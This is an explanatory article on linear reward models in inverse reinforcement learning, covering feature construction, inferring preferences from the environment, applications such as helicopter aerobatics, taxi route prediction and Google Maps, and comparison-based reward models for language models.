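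The method gives no bound on the loss, and it makes the robot avoid unfamiliar terrain even when that terrain would be highly rewarding. It also needs features that distinguish the new terrain from the old. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the features were the red, green and blue values of each terrain's colour, probably no linear reward would come close to the true one. In the earlier example, a robot that did not measure the cyclist would have no cyclist feature whose weight it could be uncertain about.

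A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), lets the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments and combines them as independent pieces of evidence. If one environment contains lava, the designer has a reason to think about it.

### What an intact vase reveals

People often forget to state preferences that their surroundings already satisfy. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) shows how to infer such preferences from the state of the environment when the robot first arrives. Suppose a person has crossed a room ten times, choosing each time between two equally short routes, and a vase stands on one of them. Someone who didn't mind breaking vases would be equally likely to take either route, so the vase would survive all ten trips with a probability of 1 in 1,024. An intact vase is therefore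 strong evidence that the person cares about it.

For every history that could have led to the present state, their algorithm computes how maximum causal entropy IRL would change the weights if that history were a demonstration. It then averages these changes according to how probable each history is. The robot adds the resulting reward to the designer's stated reward, with a constant that sets the balance between them.

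In small test environments, this method distinguished changes the person would mind from changes they wouldn't. One room had a toy train that moved along a track and broke if the robot stepped on it. The robot learned to avoid the train. A robot penalised for every change to the features broke the train at once, because a broken train stops moving and so causes no further changes. In another room, the stated reward was zero, but the robot inferred from a basket holding two apples that it should pick more.

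In a third test, one of two batteries was gone and the train was still running. The robot couldn't tell whether the person wanted the train to run or just disliked batteries. This is reward ambiguity again, but the robot put the remaining battery in the train under either explanation.

The method fails if the vase stands somewhere the person would never have walked. The vase is then intact whether or not the person cares about it, so the robot learns almost nothing about its value and breaks it. The robot also needs a reasonable estimate of how long the person has been there. When Shah and colleagues set the robot to assume 100 steps in the battery room, the only history that fitted had the person waiting until step 98 to insert a battery, and performance fell.

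Shah and colleagues' method also needs a feature for the vase. They gave the robot a count of broken vases and the exact transition probabilities, assumptions they call unrealistic. The method can supply a weight that the designer forgot, but only for a feature that the designer has already defined.

### Building features from simpler ones

Abbeel and Ng listed automatic feature construction and selection as an important open problem. When features are learned, the guarantee depends on the features the learner ends up with. The true reward must be close to a weighted sum of those features, or the extra loss of up to 2η/(1−γ) applies, and the learner's estimates of their totals must be accurate. If the learner uses the same demonstrations to choose the features and to estimate their totals, it may choose features that stand out only by chance. The original sampling argument applies again if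 the learner chooses the features from one batch of demonstrations and estimates their totals from a fresh batch.

Logical conjunctions are one source of new features. In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) studied, for instance, drivers who avoid speeding near police cars, a preference that needs a combined feature such as "fast and near police". They started with a large collection of simple components and built conjunctions of those relevant to the expert's behaviour. The reward can then transfer to any environment where the components have a meaning.

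They tested the method on a new stretch of highway after training it on another, with many irrelevant components in the list. For a driver who avoided speeding in the right lane, the results were:

| | Wrong predictions of the expert's actions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 2.41 |
| Constructed features | 22.9% | 2.31 |
| Boosting, starting from a speed feature | 24.1% | 2.41 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | 38.6% | 1.05 |
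| Random policy | 42.7% | 1.05 |

Abbeel and Ng's method did little better than a random policy when its features were the unselected components. Matching the expert on a feature can also be misleading. The boosting method, which trains classifiers to produce new features, matched the expert's average speed, but its car sometimes sped in the right lane.

For conjunctions, the guarantee still holds without a fresh batch of demonstrations, provided the original batch is modestly larger. Fifteen binary features have 32,767 possible conjunctions, and the bound that grows with log k rises from about 1,280 demonstrations for the fifteen features to about 2,820 for all the conjunctions at once. The larger number is enough for any conjunctions the learner later selects. But the apprentice has matched only the selected ones, so the guarantee doesn't cover a reward that depends on a conjunction the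 learner left out.

*Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) also builds conjunctions and keeps the reward linear in them. Its method infers which conjunctions are useful instead of fixing the set in advance. The paper reports accurate predictions of taxi drivers' behaviour from GPS records.

### Gaussian processes and neural networks

Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, drop the requirement that the reward be linear in the supplied features. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which a "kernel" sets how closely the values at two points go together. In its basic form, their kernel for states with feature vectors x and x′ is

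b · exp( −½ Σᵢ λᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² ),

where b sets the overall variance and λᵢ measures the relevance of feature i. States that agree on all the relevant features get similar rewards. If λᵢ is close to zero, feature i hardly affects the reward. The method chooses the relevances, and the rewards at a limited set of points, to make the demonstrations probable under the maximum-entropy model while keeping the reward function simple.

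In one test, a 32-by-32 grid contained coloured objects. The reward was positive near objects of both of two colours, negative near only the first, and zero elsewhere. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the learned reward led to policies about as good as those from the true reward, including on new grids. Maximum-entropy IRL did worse because its linear reward couldn't represent the combination. The earlier method of building conjunctions also did worse, probably because it assumes an optimal expert. It learned an overcomplicated reward that made the demonstrators' mistakes look deliberate.

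Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these tests to be hard for linear methods. They expect maximum-entropy IRL to do about as well when someone already knows good features.

If the relevances are fixed, the reward is again linear in known functions of the state, one for each chosen point, so the original guarantee can apply to an apprentice that matches those functions. But learning the relevances from the demonstrations changes the functions. The optimisation can also get stuck at a suboptimal solution, and Levine and colleagues had to restart it from several random points. They prove no bound on the apprentice's loss.

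A neural network can learn features from raw observations. Its last layer is often a weighted sum, so the reward still has the form w · φ(s), but training now changes φ as well as w. If training stops changing φ, the results for linear rewards apply to the fixed features. Otherwise, a guarantee has to cover every reward the network could represent. For a small network with 10,000 parameters of 16 bits each, and rewards between 0 and 1, the kind of argument that gave 1,280 demonstrations gives about 22 million. This worst-case figure is surely far too high, but it shows how much the short list of features kept the original bound low. Even with enough data, training may not find the best network.

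Networks also make errors harder to notice. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) argues that people can't easily read or amend a neural reward, and proposes selecting relevant state features automatically instead. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) use a language model and evolutionary search in *GRACE* to write the reward as a program that fits the expert's demonstrations. They report accurate rewards in simulated robotics, grid and phone-app tasks. A person can read the program and notice that it leaves out cyclists. This check is useful, but it doesn't bound the loss.

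### Asking people about features

People can sometimes provide information that their demonstrations lack. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a person teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the cup's distance from the laptop varies widely. The robot can't tell whether the distance doesn't matter or the person wasn't paying attention to it.

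Their model gives each feature its own level of attention, βᵢ, and makes the probability of a path proportional to

exp( Σᵢ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(path) ).

The demonstrations depend only on the product βᵢwᵢ of a feature's attention level and its weight, so setting either to zero has the same effect on them. The robot compares how much each feature varies across the demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations where the agent does or doesn't optimise it. It then names the doubtful features and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. In a simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, this method recovered the reward better than random requests or passively collecting more demonstrations.

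*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, replaces the new demonstrations with questions about which of two paths the person prefers. The method keeps what the demonstrations taught about the well-covered features, discards what they implied about the doubtful ones, and sets the weights of irrelevant features close to zero. Each question then tends to compare paths that differ in a doubtful feature. In simulation, the learned rewards scored 13.0% higher than with standard questions after five answers, and 11.3% higher after ten. In a study with twelve people, this method and an explanation of which feature to consider each helped significantly. But the researchers gave the robot the correct list of doubtful features in that study, so it doesn't show how well people do when the robot identifies those features incorrectly.

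Telling people to consider only one feature can also hurt performance. In the simulations with one doubtful feature, performance rose and then fell as the robot asked more questions, because the answers contained no information about how to trade that feature off against the others. Both papers assume that the important features are already on the robot's list.

Language can help identify the right features. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to mark which parts of the state matter for an instruction, so that the learned reward can ignore the rest. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) keeps a linear reward and revises its features after each round of spoken or written corrections. It finds the features from language and their weights from demonstrations. This suits the linear model because, when the robot has no feature for cyclists,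 a person can say "watch out for cyclists" far more easily than demonstrate it.

The guarantee can apply again once the list contains the right features. However, people correct a robot that has already learned from earlier demonstrations, so the new features may depend on those demonstrations. To use the original sampling bound, the learner would need demonstrations collected after the last change to the list.

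## Where has the linear model been used, and where has it been replaced?

Linear rewards have worked best in tasks such as route planning, where people could already list the features that mattered. Researchers turned to neural networks for tasks where nobody could write that list, such as controlling a robot that sees through a camera. On Google Maps, though, adding features to a linear reward helped more than replacing it with a neural network.

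### Aerobatic helicopters

The first autonomous helicopter to flip forwards and roll sideways at low speed used a linear reward with 24 features. Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) chose the features by hand in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*. The features were the squares of the control inputs, the changes in those inputs from one step to the next, the errors in the helicopter's state relative to a target manoeuvre, and the accumulated errors. The reward is linear in the weights but quadratic in the helicopter's state. This suits the planner, which repeatedly approximates the problem by one with linear dynamics and a quadratic reward.

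To find the reward weights, the researchers recorded a helicopter pilot's flight and ran Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Its intermediate weights were often unsafe to fly, so they set the weights by hand, changing those for the features on which the helicopter's flight differed most from the pilot's. For the flip, they spent about an hour finding weights that worked in simulation. With these weights, the real helicopter oscillated, which it never did when the pilot flew it, so they increased the penalty for changing the controls.

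The 2004 theory's guarantee covers only the mixture of policies as a whole, so individual policies in it can still be bad. Drawing one of them might crash a real helicopter.

Abbeel and colleagues measured accuracy on the "tail-in funnel", in which the helicopter flies sideways in a circle with its tail towards the centre. Over twelve circuits, the typical error was 1.5 metres in position and 15 degrees in heading. Expert pilots can keep that up for one or two circuits at most. The result reflects the whole system, including a dynamics model learned from flight data, but it doesn't test the IRL algorithm's weights, because the helicopter didn't fly with them.

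Later work made the reward weights much less important. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, learned the target manoeuvre itself from demonstrations. The pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and they kept about five of the better attempts. Their algorithm aligns these attempts in time and uses a model of the helicopter's dynamics to infer the flight the pilot was aiming for. Averaging the attempts moment by moment would fail, because the pilot flies at a different pace each time and the average may be physically impossible.

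With that target, a fairly wide range of reward functions worked. The researchers think this is because the inferred target is very close to something the helicopter can fly, so all the errors can be close to zero and almost any weights on them favour the same flight. If the target is impossible, the controller has to accept some errors to reduce others, and the weights determine which. Since the features measure distance from the target, the demonstrations were now used more to learn the features than the weights. The resulting controllers flew as well as the expert pilot and often better.

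### Parking lots and taxi routes

A car in a parking lot moves slowly, and its designers can fairly easily list the criteria for a good path. Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008), in *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*, used a few demonstrations to infer the trade-offs between such criteria for a robotic car. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto list the criteria as curvature, smoothness, distance to obstacles and alignment with the lot's principal directions. The driver demonstrates in one lot, and the planner then uses the learned weights in another. The four criteria mean the same thing in both lots because none refers to a particular place.

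Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum-entropy IRL on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, each of which was a state. The 22 features came from the road database and included the miles driven on each type of road, in each speed category and on roads with each number of lanes, as well as the number of turns of each kind. All trips shared the same weights, even though each had its own destination.

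They fitted the weights to 20% of the usable trips and predicted the other 7,403 from their start and end points. The results were:

| Model | Route distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Noise added to each action | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The last three models all learn weights for a linear reward. Learning the weights with action-level noise gained 5.4 percentage points over the fastest-route model, and switching to maximum entropy added another 1.1. Learning the weights therefore mattered more here than the choice of noise model.

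Ziebart and colleagues converted the learned weights to seconds by assuming that interstate traffic moves at 65 miles per hour. On that scale, each road segment added a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds, which discourages routes made of many short roads.

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), by the same team, asked students and taxi drivers what else affects their choice of route. When 21 students chose among seven routes between two familiar places, no more than eight chose the same route under any conditions, and only six kept to one route regardless of time of day or snow. The taxi drivers rated accidents, construction and time of day as the strongest influences on their own routes.

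The researchers then added features for accidents, congestion and closures, using traffic reports collected every 15 minutes. They also made separate copies of the road features for different times of day and for weekdays and weekends. The reward stayed linear, but it could now be lower for a mile of interstate in rush hour than at night. They also gave each road segment its own feature, to capture anything the database left out.

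When given the destination, this version correctly predicted 93.2% of turns at junctions, compared with 91.0% without the contextual features and 86.2% for the best model based only on how often drivers had made each turn. It also predicted 82.6% of route distance correctly, compared with 78.8% in the table. However, the team trained it on 80% of the trips instead of 20%, so the new features may not account for all of the improvement.

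### Why robotics moved to neural networks

A road database already contains most of the features a route planner needs, but few people could write a formula that detects from the pixels of a camera image that a cup is about to spill. A neural network can learn such features from the image, but IRL with a network still requires planning. Maximum-entropy IRL has to recompute its model's average behaviour after every change to the reward, and exact planning is usually impossible for a robot arm with continuous positions and speeds.

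Guided cost learning, which Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel introduced in 2016, estimates that average from samples. Let R(ζ) be the total reward that the network gives to a path ζ. To make the demonstrations more probable, the learner changes the network's parameters in the direction

(average of ∇R over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇R over the model's own paths),

where ∇R is the slope of R with respect to the parameters. With a linear reward, ∇R is simply the path's feature vector, and this becomes the gap between the expert's and the model's features. For the second average, the robot draws paths from a policy q and gives each one a weight proportional to exp(R(ζ))/q(ζ), which corrects for the difference between q and the model. It also keeps improving q, so that the samples come from paths that matter under the current reward.

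Adversarial imitation uses the same kind of alternation. One network, the generator, produces behaviour. Another, the discriminator, tries to distinguish it from the expert's. Abbeel and Ng's planner and weights already play these two roles. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) explains the version called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), in which the discriminator's estimate that an action came from the expert is

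D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s)).

Here π is the generator's policy and f is a learned function. The generator's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s). The generator therefore maximises f plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, much as in maximum-entropy IRL. AIRL also splits f into a reward and a potential-shaping term, which can't be identified from behaviour in a single environment. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) uses similar adversarial training but learns a policy without recovering a reward.

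Neural networks still need well-chosen inputs. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* applied AIRL to 24,470 taxi trips on a network of 712 road links in Shanghai. In preliminary tests, the standard version produced trips that went in loops or never arrived, probably because its reward depended only on the current link and the direction of travel, not on the destination. The researchers fixed this by adding features such as the shortest distance to the destination and the number of turns on the way there. Their AIRL model then did consistently better than GAIL, though not by much.

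*Driving Style Encoder* (2019) argues that linear rewards for automated driving are tedious to tune by hand, and that weights that suit one traffic situation may not suit another. It proposes a network that generates a different reward function for each situation. The Pittsburgh team's separate weights for rush hour are a simple version of this idea, but they require someone to list the situations in advance.

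Some newer robots act without a separate reward model. Gammelli and colleagues describe a shift towards end-to-end systems, including vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions directly into actions. They still teach both approaches, because combining hand-designed and learned parts is often useful. Linear rewards remain common in research on robots that adapt to one person. In the 2026 studies described earlier, where people correct a robot's features in words or answer its questions about them, the reward is still a weighted sum. This makes sense when a person gives only a few demonstrations or answers, which may be enough to learn a few weights but not to train a large network.

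### Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) compared three kinds of reward: a linear one, a neural network, and one with a separate weight for every road segment. Google had enough data to train all three, with 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation, on a road network with about 200 million states. The features included predicted travel time, distance, road surface, speed limit and road type.

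The last of these is also a linear reward, with one indicator feature per segment and a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. All the models started from an existing set of hand-tuned penalties. In nine test cities, the best IRL algorithm gave these results:

| Reward | Parameters worldwide | Exact matches, driving | Overlap, driving | Exact matches, two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | – | 40.3% | 65.7% | 45.1% |
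| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.7% | 68.2% | 44.8% |
| Linear | 3,900 | 45.5% | 69.7% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 69.6% | 50.0% |
| One weight per segment | 360 million | 49.3% | 71.0% | 54.1% |
| Network plus segment weights | 360 million | 50.3% | 70.9% | 55.6% |

An exact match means the recommended route is identical to the one the person took. Overlap is the share of segments in either route that appear in both.

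Replacing the ordinary linear reward with a network raised exact matches for driving by 0.7 percentage points, while giving each road segment its own weight raised them by 3.7. Adding the network to the segment weights raised exact matches by another 1.0 point but did not improve overlap. The listed features evidently omitted facts about particular roads, which a network given only those features can't recover. In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a good route as private because of a gate that is never closed. The model with segment weights corrected for this error by learning a large positive reward for that segment.

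But segment weights provide no information about roads that nobody has driven. Used alone, they also gave people's actual routes a much lower probability than the ordinary linear reward did, even though their top recommendation was right more often. This suggests that the model was far too confident when it was wrong. The model that combined segment weights with the network gave the actual routes the highest probability of all.

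The full worldwide model matched 49.6% of driving trips exactly, compared with 42.8% for the hand-tuned penalties. But the trips came from people using Google Maps navigation at the time, so some were probably following its suggestions. A model that predicts those trips well is partly predicting what Google Maps already recommended. The researchers acknowledge that the model will learn some rewards that don't reflect people's actual preferences.

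They also give a practical reason to learn a reward instead of a policy. A policy has to cover every combination of current road and destination, but a reward needs only one number for each transition between segments. Google can calculate those numbers in advance, store them and use a fast search algorithm to answer each request. This works equally well whether the reward is linear or a neural network.

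### Teaching a robot that matches features

Someone who teaches a robot can choose what to show it, unlike the taxi drivers, who were just doing their job. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) treat teaching and learning as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. They propose this game as a formal definition of value alignment, the problem of making an autonomous system's actions serve the people around it. If the robot learns that the human wants coffee, it should bring the human coffee rather than adopt the human's reward as its own and want coffee for itself.

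In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, so the reward is linear in the number of each. The human acts first and can make two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes it is watching an expert concludes only that θ is below 0.5. If it initially considered all values of θ equally likely, its average estimate is now 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore lowers the value of the human's own output by 0.02 and raises the value of the robot's by 4.1.

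The same calculation shows when the human should teach by making one of each. For θ below 0.5, doing so lowers the reward from the human's own work by 1 − 2θ and raises the reward from the robot's work by 50 − 90(1 − θ) = 90θ − 40. The gain exceeds the loss when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the human should make one of each for any θ between 0.446 and 0.554, whereas an expert acting alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

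The robot in this example plans with its average estimate of θ, which is correct because the reward is linear. If the robot is uncertain about the weights w, the expected value of a policy is E[w · μ(π)] = E[w] · μ(π), so only the average weights matter once the robot can learn nothing more.

A similar problem arises when the robot matches features. Imagine a room with two good places, one slightly better than the other. An expert goes straight to the better one and stays there. The feature for the other place is then zero throughout the demonstration, so the robot has no evidence that it is worth anything. A teacher would spend some time in both places. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore choose the demonstration τ that maximises

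w · φ(τ) − η‖φ_w − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) contains the demonstration's feature totals and φ_w contains the totals that the robot would expect, on average, from someone with weights w. The constant η sets how much reward the teacher gives up to make the demonstration more informative.

They tested this in a simulated grid with 3 or 10 features and 500 random sets of weights for each demonstration strategy. The robot used maximum-entropy IRL to learn from one demonstration, then acted on its own. The results were:

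| | Expert, 3 features | Teacher, 3 features | Expert, 10 features | Teacher, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's loss of reward | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Error in the inferred reward | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

With ten features, the teacher reduced the robot's loss by almost three quarters, although the inferred reward was nearly as wrong as before. The researchers say teaching helps especially with ten features, but their numbers don't strongly support this. The absolute gain was 11.8 with ten features and 11.1 with three, and the proportional gain was much larger with three.

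The teacher in this experiment was a computer program that knew exactly how the robot learns, which a person would have to guess. Still, if people naturally show a robot more than the most efficient way of doing a task, an algorithm that treats their demonstrations as optimal behaviour is based on a wrong assumption.

### Comparisons and language models

Language-model training uses both demonstrations and comparisons. Developers train a model to reproduce good written answers, which is behavioural cloning. They also show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the choices to train a reward model that scores new answers. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores.

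As with the neural rewards described earlier, the score is usually w · φ, where a large network turns a prompt and an answer into the vector φ. Suppose a person chooses between answers A and B in the way that the maximum-entropy model chooses between paths. With only two options, the probability of choosing A is

exp(w · φ(A)) / (exp(w · φ(A)) + exp(w · φ(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · (φ(A) − φ(B)))).

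This is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. It avoids the sum over all possible paths that makes learning from demonstrations so computationally demanding. If the features are fixed, finding w is ordinary logistic regression, which needs no planner or transition probabilities.

Comparisons can also provide information that demonstrations lack. In the earlier toll-road example, the driver's trips revealed only the combined cost of entering and leaving the toll road. Asking the driver to compare a trip that ends on the toll road with a longer one that avoids it would help separate the two costs. But the driver has to judge trips without taking them, and each answer conveys at most one bit of information, while a demonstrated route through twenty junctions, with two equally plausible choices at each, conveys twenty bits.

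With a fixed φ, standard statistical theory shows how the error depends on the number of features k and the number of comparisons n. If the choices follow the model above and are mostly close calls, the average squared error in the estimated difference between two answers' scores is about 4k/n, once n is large enough. With 100,000 comparisons, the typical error is then:

| Features | Typical error in the score difference | Estimated preference when the true one is 50% |
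|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 50.5% |
| 4,096 | 0.40 | 60% |

This calculation covers only pairs of answers like those people compared. A language model optimized for high scores may produce answers unlike any of these, for which the estimated weights can be badly wrong. A designer can subtract from each score a margin that grows with the score's uncertainty, much as inverse reward design has a robot plan for the worst plausible weights. The calculation also does not apply if training changes φ as well as w, which it usually does.

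Some reward models instead score each answer on a short list of readable criteria, such as accuracy, completeness and politeness. The reward is a weighted sum of these scores, and people can inspect and change the weights. However, a neural network may still produce the scores, so readable weights don't guarantee that the accuracy score measures accuracy.

A weighted sum also lets a good score on one criterion make up for a bad score on another. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and politeness 0.4. An answer that loses 0.2 in accuracy but gains 0.4 in politeness scores 0.04 higher overall, whether the original answer was almost perfect or mostly wrong. If politeness should count only when an answer is accurate, the designer has to add a feature for the combination of accuracy and politeness.
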